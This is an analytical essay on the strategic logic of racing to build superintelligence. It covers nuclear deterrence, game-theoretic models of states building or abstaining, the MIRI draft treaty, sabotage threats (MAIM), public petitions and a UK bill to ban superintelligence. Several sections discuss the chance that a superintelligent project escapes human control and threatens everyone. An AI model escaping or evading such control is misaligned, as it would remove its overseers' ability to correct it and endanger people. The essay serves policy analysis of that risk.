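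The standard for a decisive advantage is very high. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If AI made the team a thousand times more productive, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. At ten thousand times, it would have only a modest share of the world's output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

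*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power and water systems. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and could impose its will on its rivals. It might do so by making the oceans transparent, so that submarines could no longer hide, or by building a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly decisive in the sense used here, because under subnuclear dominance a rival could still destroy the leading state's cities.

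They also argue that superintelligence is more than a weapon, because it would speed up all later military innovation, and that the only nation to have it might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Bostrom's readers had debated the same comparison in 2014. The few hundred Spaniards who brought down the empire had help from disease, which killed many of their enemies, and from large numbers of local people who fought on their side.

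*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions that would have to hold for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. Its military capability would have to leap forward very rapidly, and the new capability would have to undermine nuclear powers' ability to retaliate. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build superintelligence too and keep up, or notice the danger early and interfere. Katzke and Futerman assume these conditions without defending them, because they aim to show that a race would be self-defeating even if the conditions held.

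### Would the leap be sudden?

The best-developed case for a sudden leap comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the thinking done by people. Once AI can do nearly all the mental work of researchers, total research effort would grow at something like the AI rate. They estimate the effect on technology with a standard economic model:

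growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research, so if the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year. To fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort rises fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which gives more than 300 years of progress in the model.

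One objection is that research needs laboratories, materials and time as well as thought, so more scientists can't make a drug trial finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that simulations could replace some experiments, that AI could design the remaining ones extremely well, and that fast progress in mathematics or computing would raise the average rate of progress even if other fields made no progress.

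Their notes show how much the result depends on this. In an alternative version of the model, extra researchers help less and less because some experiments have to follow one another. The same ten-million-fold increase then gives growth of about 20% a year, while a century of progress in a decade requires about 15%. That version ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they accept that the case is no longer clear. Average growth across fields is also a poor guide to military power. A breakthrough in pure mathematics doesn't by itself locate submarines, and the fields that might do so depend on sensors, ships and testing at sea.

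Armed forces would have to adopt whatever AI invented. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The collection is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, but Fearon applies his arguments to superintelligence as well. Even if AI produced a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, and officers would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. Fearon suggests that the greatest military benefit might go to whichever country used AI to reform its arms industry, and such reform depends more on politics and organisation than on having the most capable AI.

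Militaries are also cautious about adopting AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that a key obstacle for the American armed forces is the difficulty of fully testing AI in critical systems. An army that feared defeat might accept more risk, as armies did with gas in 1915.

Cyberattack is the best candidate for a sudden leap, because turning a new idea into a cyberweapon doesn't require a factory. Fearon accepts that if one side could disable its enemy's communications while fixing every weakness in its own, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether that is realistic.

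### Could it defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear power deters attack because it could still retaliate after its enemy struck first. To end that deterrence, superintelligence would have to let its owner destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or intercept them in flight.

The threat to deterrence is worth taking seriously. Networks of drones could follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons might knock out an enemy's command systems very quickly, and that the mere impression that a rival could do these things might be enough to undermine deterrence.

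Fearon doubts that a disarming strike could be reliable. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If it had 200 separate targets and a 99% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all would be about 13%. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.97% for each target.

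That calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that governments can disconnect these systems from outside networks more thoroughly, and that the effect of an attack would probably be temporary. Defenders could also add decoys or move submarines into large lakes such as Superior and Baikal. He thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely, and a country could still get around it by smuggling a bomb across the border or sending one in an underwater drone.

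*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the AI race, shows how much the reliability of a strike matters. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, the prize must be worth more than about 122 if π is 90%, but more than 9,100 if π is 10%. For the AI race, the model instead assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the loser completely and face no retaliation. If Fearon is right, that assumption is wrong, and the loser still has its nuclear weapons.

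His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China and South Korea, but whose nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion by any of them. Enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't change this, so a country that grew rich might still be unable to coerce a poor one. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that if AGI doesn't disrupt nuclear deterrence, the winner of the race will not "rule the world".

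Experts still disagree about how much AI threatens nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment fellow and a former White House technology official conclude that AI probably won't end deterrence. They agree that if it did, it could give one state unrivalled power to threaten and dominate others.

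Fearon's case is the stronger one for countries that already hide their weapons well and have time to respond. But his countermeasures take years to build, and a government has to notice the danger first. If technology suddenly advanced ten times as fast, a rival might not have those years. The two conditions that Katzke and Futerman describe are therefore linked, since a faster leap would make retaliation easier to defeat. Fearon's argument also gives little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons. He accepts that an early user of AI could seize territory from them, so subnuclear dominance is more plausible than a strategic monopoly.

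### How long would a lead last?

A lead is decisive only if it is large and lasts long enough to use. Bostrom's readers argued about whether the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. In practice, its monopoly lasted four years, and it couldn't even get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan.

The current lead in AI is small by some measures. The research firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newest model 58 points on its index of general ability (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, September 2026). Earlier that month, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tied for first place with 53, so the leading American firms are very close to one another. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3, about 12 points behind the leader and just ahead of two other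 Chinese models at 45 and 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026). The index doesn't convert points into months of lead, and it can't measure systems that companies keep secret.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage. A stolen model is easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because the thief needs computers rather than a uranium plant. But the thief may have far fewer computers than the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on its supply of advanced AI chips as well as on the quality of its AI.

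A short lead could also matter more if progress accelerated. At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lead would be like a five-year lead today. The Soviet Union survived being four years behind the United States on the atomic bomb, but nobody knows whether it would have survived if the gap had kept growing.

### Is superintelligence hype?

Some critics reject the premise that machines could become superintelligent. An essay in the magazine Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, not a quantity in which machines can overtake people. It adds that computers have long helped to write their own programs, and that almost every process of improvement eventually reaches a limit.

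The point about measurement does little to settle the military question, because a navy that could find its enemy's submarines would gain the same advantage whether or not anyone called its software intelligent. Improvement must stop somewhere, but the limit could be far above human ability. The essay is more persuasive when it warns against assuming that improvement in one task means improvement in everything.

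Fearon also thinks that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more of a placeholder than a definition. If people can credit superintelligence with any power that physics allows, every defence fails by assumption, and sensible policy discussion becomes impossible. He prefers to start with what it probably couldn't do, such as predict a coin toss that decides where a general will attack.

Other sceptics think superintelligence is possible but far away. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warned that rising costs and a shortage of data might slow AI progress. AI's large improvements since then have weakened that argument. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many people now expect this within a decade. Karl Mueller, another contributor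 to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks that economies and armies would need more than a few years to absorb it.

If superintelligence is decades away, a stigma has more time to grow before many people depend on the technology. But companies are already spending as if powerful AI were close.

### The money at stake

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annual recurring revenue (current sales projected over a whole year) of nearly $70 billion by late September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). In August, The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion. A jump that large in seven weeks is hard to believe unless the two figures cover different things. OpenAI's finance chief put the 2025 figure at over $20 billion.

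Its main rival, Anthropic, had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (August 2026) in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. None of these numbers is audited, and none measures profit.

Investors value the firms at many times their sales. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The target valuation is about 20 times OpenAI's reported yearly revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect the company to grow a great deal.

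Spending on equipment is better documented, because listed companies announce it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a Financial Times count cited in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. The chipmaker Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July, including $89 billion from data centres (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, Fortune, August 2026).

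The British slave trade gives a rough sense of scale. Kaufmann and Pape estimated that ending it cost Britain 1.78% of national income a year, including 0.55% from the trade itself and supplies to the traders. The American economy produces roughly $31 trillion a year. The reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic together come to about 0.4% of that, a little less than the 0.55% for the slave trade and its suppliers. The four companies' planned spending comes to more than 2%, above the 1.78% estimated for abolition as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of national income.

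These comparisons are loose. Revenue is not the same as income, and some of the capital spending is unrelated to AI or takes place outside the United States. Kaufmann and Pape also averaged losses over sixty years. Above all, a ban on superintelligence would not abolish chatbots or coding assistants, which bring in today's revenue. The loss would be whatever investors expect superintelligence to earn beyond what ordinary AI could, and the valuations don't separate the two. That loss could be close to nothing or much larger than the companies' present value.

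The money still gives the technology defenders, even if superintelligence itself never earns a dollar.

### Why a mistaken belief is enough

A government decides whether to build a weapon based on what it believes the weapon will do, so V and L in the two-state example are beliefs. Mueller argues that the real rate of progress towards AGI matters less to international stability than what leaders think about it. Even if Fearon is right that superintelligence won't defeat nuclear deterrence, governments could still race to build it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise examines the premise that China would *expect* to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

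Leaders don't need to be sure that superintelligence will be decisive to build it. Suppose that V and L are both 100 if it proves decisive and zero if it doesn't, and that stigma reduces the value of building by 5. A state will then build if it thinks the chance that superintelligence will be decisive is more than 5%, so a president persuaded that the chance was only 10% would still build. Like the earlier example, this ignores any harm superintelligence might do to its builder.

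Leaders have overrated technologies before, as Haig did with gas and Johnson with space. A mistaken belief about superintelligence may be harder to correct, because nobody can test superintelligence before building it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. A campaign to stigmatize superintelligence would have to succeed during such a period.

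Opponents of landmines could argue that mines were of little military use, but opponents of superintelligence more often warn that it would be immensely powerful. That warning may frighten the public into condemning superintelligence, but it may also persuade generals that their country must build it first.

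## Does the risk of losing control remove the incentive to build?

Realists can answer a moral objection to superintelligence by pointing to what a state would lose by falling behind. That answer is weaker against the objection that nobody could control it, because a weapon its owner can't control gives no advantage. A government that believed superintelligence was uncontrollable would have a selfish reason to support a ban, and even a weak stigma might be enough to keep it from building.

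Earlier weapons offer only one close parallel. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman note that one of them, Arthur Compton, later said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. The physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn and went ahead with the test. Nobody knows how to do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

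### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. These beliefs lead people to call for a race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that if the beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

One danger of building superintelligence is war. If it could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. In one war game about an AI race, the players who fell behind regularly started fighting. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this risk in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be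 racing. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to be careful. Spying adds to the problem, because leaks help a rival catch up but preventing them gives the rival more reason to attack.

Another danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if AI improves fast enough to give the winner a decisive lead, which is the case that makes racing attractive. Such fast improvement would leave little time to find out whether methods that controlled a weaker system still worked on a stronger one. Competition would also draw money and people away from work on control.

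The last danger is that superintelligence might stay under control but put too much power in too few hands. Whoever ran the project would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end American democracy. This is a good reason for voters to oppose a race, but a much weaker one for a ruler who expects to be in charge.

The argument about control is the strongest of the three because it links the size of the advantage to the risk of losing control. A slow, manageable improvement in AI might be safe, but it wouldn't be decisive. The link is uncertain, though. A government might believe that early AI systems could do the research needed to control later ones, so that the risk would fall just as a decisive advantage came within reach. Some AI companies have made this research a goal for their systems.

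Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the outcome is close to certain. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they call AI development "a race to suicide" and say that any government that understood this would want a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has not fired them at its enemies.

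The comparison with North Korea supports only part of the argument. It shows that a reckless government can avoid certain destruction, but that government still built the weapon, and according to the argument, building superintelligence is already the fatal step. Leaders also know what a nuclear explosion does, whereas they may not believe the argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

### Adding a shared danger

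The earlier two-state example left out any harm the technology might do to its builder. To add it, let c be the chance that a project escapes control, and D the loss to everyone if one does. For simplicity, suppose that c is the same whether one state builds or both do, and that V, the gain from building alone, equals L, the loss if only the rival builds. As before, S is the penalty from stigma and q is the state's belief that its rival will abstain. The state then builds if

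(1 − c)V − qcD > S.

The first term is the value of the advantage, reduced by the chance of losing control. The second is the danger the state adds by building. It is multiplied by q because, if the rival will build anyway, the danger exists whatever this state does.

Suppose V and L are 100, D is 1,000, S is 5 and c is 10%. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example. The state's average results are:

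| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State builds | −15 | −105 |
| State abstains | 0 | −190 |

If the state is certain that its rival will abstain, q is 1 and the left side of the formula is 90 − 100 = −10, so the state abstains. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to build or abstain, the left side is 90 − 50 = 40, so it builds. It abstains only if it is at least 85% sure that its rival will abstain. A shared danger therefore restrains each state only to the extent that it expects the other to abstain.

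Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building regardless of what its rival does, but in a trust dilemma it does better by matching its rival, and both states prefer mutual restraint. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both abstain and 1 if both build, while a lone builder gets 2 and the other state gets 0. With those values, a state should abstain if it thinks its rival has more than about an 11% chance of abstaining. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

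The gap between 11% and 85% comes mostly from how much a state loses by being the only one to hold back. In their illustration, holding back alone leaves a state just one point worse off than joining the race. But they also assume that superintelligence would put a state without it at its rival's mercy, which seems much worse than a one-point loss. If the loss is larger, their conclusion that states prefer mutual restraint still holds, but their conclusion that a little trust is enough may not.

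Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. If American leaders fear Chinese dominance as much as human extinction, they will build, because that is the smaller risk. Building can be rational for a state that cares only about its own survival, even though it endangers everyone else.

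The risk of losing control does make a stigma more effective. A state that sees a 50% chance of its rival abstaining would now hold back if the penalty exceeded 40, rather than 100.

The example also assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project had an independent 10% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be 19%. The state would then lose 195 if both built, slightly more than the 190 it would lose by abstaining alone, so it would abstain whatever its rival did. The 5-point difference comes entirely from stigma. However, two projects that used similar methods would probably fail for similar reasons, so the true chance is probably between 10% and 19%, though haste could raise it.

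### What leaders believe about the danger

The realist's best reply is that c, like V and L, is a belief, and leaders may not share it. With these numbers, a state that puts the chance of losing control below about 8.6% will build even if it is certain that its rival won't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants the point on its website, which says that some government might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A state that puts the chance of losing control at 95% or more will abstain even if its rival is sure to build.

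Expert estimates fall between these extremes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, gave a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2023. In a survey of AI researchers that year, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. These figures don't measure quite the same thing as c, but they suggest that a government could find a respectable expert to support either decision.

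Each government is also likely to trust its own project more than its rival's. American officials might think that their engineers had a 5% chance of losing control and China's had 20%, while Chinese officials thought the reverse. Both would then build, and each could sincerely claim to be protecting the world from the other's carelessness. Doubts about control can therefore encourage a race as well as discourage one. Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him.

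Superintelligence that people could control would still be attractive. If people condemn it because they might lose control of it, anyone who claimed to have solved that problem would remove the main reason for a ban. The moral condemnation of gas didn't depend on whether engineers could make it safer for the army that used it. Some people would still object to the concentration of power, but generals would have less reason to listen to them.

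### The draft agreement

If a state holds back only when it trusts its rival to do the same, a treaty needs to create that trust. The most detailed attempt is a full draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It would bar its members from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

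Since nobody can predict when AI will reach that level, the draft limits the computing power that goes into training a model. Engineers measure this in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The main limits are:

| What a member does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Trains one with between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
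| Trains one with less than 10^22 | Allowed without oversight |
| Owns a cluster more powerful than 16 leading AI chips of 2025, worth about $500,000 | Must keep it in a declared, monitored site |

Any training over the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a company intended. By 2025, developers had already trained models above the upper limit, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times that amount. People could still use existing models and build AI for specific purposes such as medicine or driving.

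The draft also bans some research, a step its drafters call necessary but regrettable. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in just over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Inspectors would interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

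Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States and China would control the agreement together, and each could veto its decisions. Each country would run its own checks as well as relying on the agreement's staff. If both agreed that a site looked suspicious, inspectors could demand to see it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

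This would probably raise q a lot for the largest projects. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 advanced chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find, and they acknowledge that a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice. That would matter only if someone could build superintelligence that way.

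Secrets are the other difficulty, as Coe and Vaynman would predict. Before a medium-sized training run, a company would have to show inspectors all its code and data. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites, which makes it easier to accept but leaves gaps where a government would most want to cheat. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy until it succeeded. Governments could then reveal little to inspectors by keeping the project separate from the computers their armed forces use. They acknowledge that this would become harder if developers learned to train such a system with far fewer chips or in many scattered places.

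### Two weak precedents

The draft's preamble and opening article follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Scher and colleagues also adapt the treaty's bargain, so that only countries that join and accept inspection could own large numbers of AI chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but follows its rules and admits inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for AI.

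But the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest powers keep their weapons, while the draft asks the two leading AI powers to stop first. The draft would also have to prevent every attempt to build superintelligence, whereas some countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and say that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war.

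The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has been cited as an early ban on a new weapon. But it did not ban making the lasers, so the draft would have to go much further, and the United States could do without its lasers. The protocol shows that governments can act early, but not that they will when the weapon might be decisive.

Scher and colleagues say that precedents can show an arrangement is feasible but not that it will work in this case. They also accept that the agreement would cost industry money, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets. In 2025 they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign it, so they proposed starting with smaller steps to build confidence. By their account, governments would have to believe in the danger before inspection could help much.

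### Threatening to sabotage rivals

A state could also hold back from building because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival trying to get superintelligence first might secretly spoil the rival's training runs, attack the project with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to build superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that saboteurs could also attack the supply of chips, and that such a standoff may be the default outcome.

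MAIM has an advantage over the argument that a race defeats itself because it doesn't require leaders to agree about the chance of losing control. If a rival kept control of superintelligence, it might dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Other governments have reason to stop the project in either case.

Suppose V and L are 100, S is 5, and there is no danger of losing control. If sabotage only stopped projects, a state would keep building unless its rival could stop it more than 95% of the time. If each successful attack also destroyed equipment worth 50 to the victim, a success rate of about 63% would be enough to deter it. The threat of sabotage therefore deters better when attacks also do damage, but more damaging attacks are more likely to start a war.

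According to Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the case for MAIM starts with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a nuclear power would have less reason to risk a war to stop a rival's project.

Governments would also have to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than MAIM's proposers admit. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show how capable the model inside has become. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi could at least expect a test to reveal that a rival was developing a hydrogen bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough and do enough damage, but notes that governments could deliberately improve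 both abilities.

Governments could also improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance may make secret sabotage impossible, and that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack. Governments could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

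States have sabotaged rivals' programmes before, but not those of equals. The draft agreement would also let members use force as a last resort. It cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre today would mean attacking a nuclear power.

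Opponents also question whether sabotage would be legitimate. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND, and Rehman and his colleagues have called the threat "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a state trying to dominate the world is the coercive one, and that stopping it is self-defence. It concedes that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expects norms to change as governments come to understand what is at stake.

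That concession gives stigma a role in the threat. A government that bombed a data centre could justify the attack much more easily if other countries already considered the project illegitimate. To settle this in advance, the draft agreement would have its members promise not to treat a limited attack on a forbidden project as aggression, and would require the attacker to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

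Fear of sabotage could also give a stigma time to grow, since a technology that nobody has built has fewer defenders. But fear alone is not a taboo, and a government that held back only because it expected an attack would start again once it could hide or protect its data centres.

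## Are governments and companies treating superintelligence as the claim predicts?

If the decisive version of the uselessness claim is right, people with no stake in superintelligence will call for a ban, and the states closest to building it will refuse binding limits. Governments will condemn accidents and misuse, which they can do without giving anything up, but they won't condemn building superintelligence.

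Some of these predictions test the claim better than others. Campaigns often begin with people outside the industry they attack, so constructivists would also expect outsiders to be the first to oppose superintelligence. A leading state's refusal is stronger evidence, although Parliament rejected abolition of the slave trade for years before it agreed, and the campaign against superintelligence is little more than a year old. The claim would be seriously weakened if a leading state made it a crime to build superintelligence, or if the companies best placed to build it gave it up.

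### Who has called for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush. That is a sensible aim, because a stigma works only if people know that others share it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had ignored the same group's 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt in AI training.

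The signatories were unusually varied. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry. Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the American armed forces, also signed, which a realist might not expect. But he had retired, and nobody on the list was then running a government or a leading AI company. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the statement had more than 50,000 signatures by November 2025. The total was 71,390 in late July 2026, so roughly 70% came in the first few weeks.

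The statement's demands fall short of a taboo. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Engineers could meet one of the statement's two conditions by solving the problem of control. The other, public support, is closer to a moral objection, since no engineering result could satisfy it.

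Polls suggest that the public would support a conditional ban. A poll that the institute released with the statement found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of principles from a coalition of campaign groups, reports a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69% wanted a conditional prohibition. Campaigners published both polls, and it is easy to agree that something dangerous should wait until it is safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the results when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, including people who would accept a race under rules and people who were unsure.

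Poll questions that mention a trade-off give better evidence. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites figures showing that four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. It also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But nobody in these polls had to choose between a ban and falling behind China.

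The prediction that support comes from outsiders is least accurate for the companies' own staff. When two American lawmakers proposed a ban in September 2026, a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic earlier that month. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, quotes his warning that the developers think superintelligence "could kill us all" before 2030.

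These are a few people among thousands, and others with similar fears keep working. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for keeping Anthropic's models in line with what their users want, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Unlike Harold Urey, who was soon embarrassed by the hydrogen bomb, most people who build advanced AI don't yet seem embarrassed by their work.

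### Two bills that would make building a crime

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti runs, drafted it. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a version from May, defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage national security because it could neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

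Under the draft, anyone who deliberately or recklessly tried to develop superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was larger. Good intentions and compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be defences. The draft also forbids letting AI do AI research with substantial autonomy, meaning without a person approving the aims and methods at each stage. It binds the Crown, so the ban on building superintelligence would also apply to the British government.

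The government refused to support the bill before Sobel had presented it, though it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that day. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government help, and according to Mondaq this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. Sobel presented the bill mainly as a way to make the government face the danger, and hoped Britain would raise the issue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

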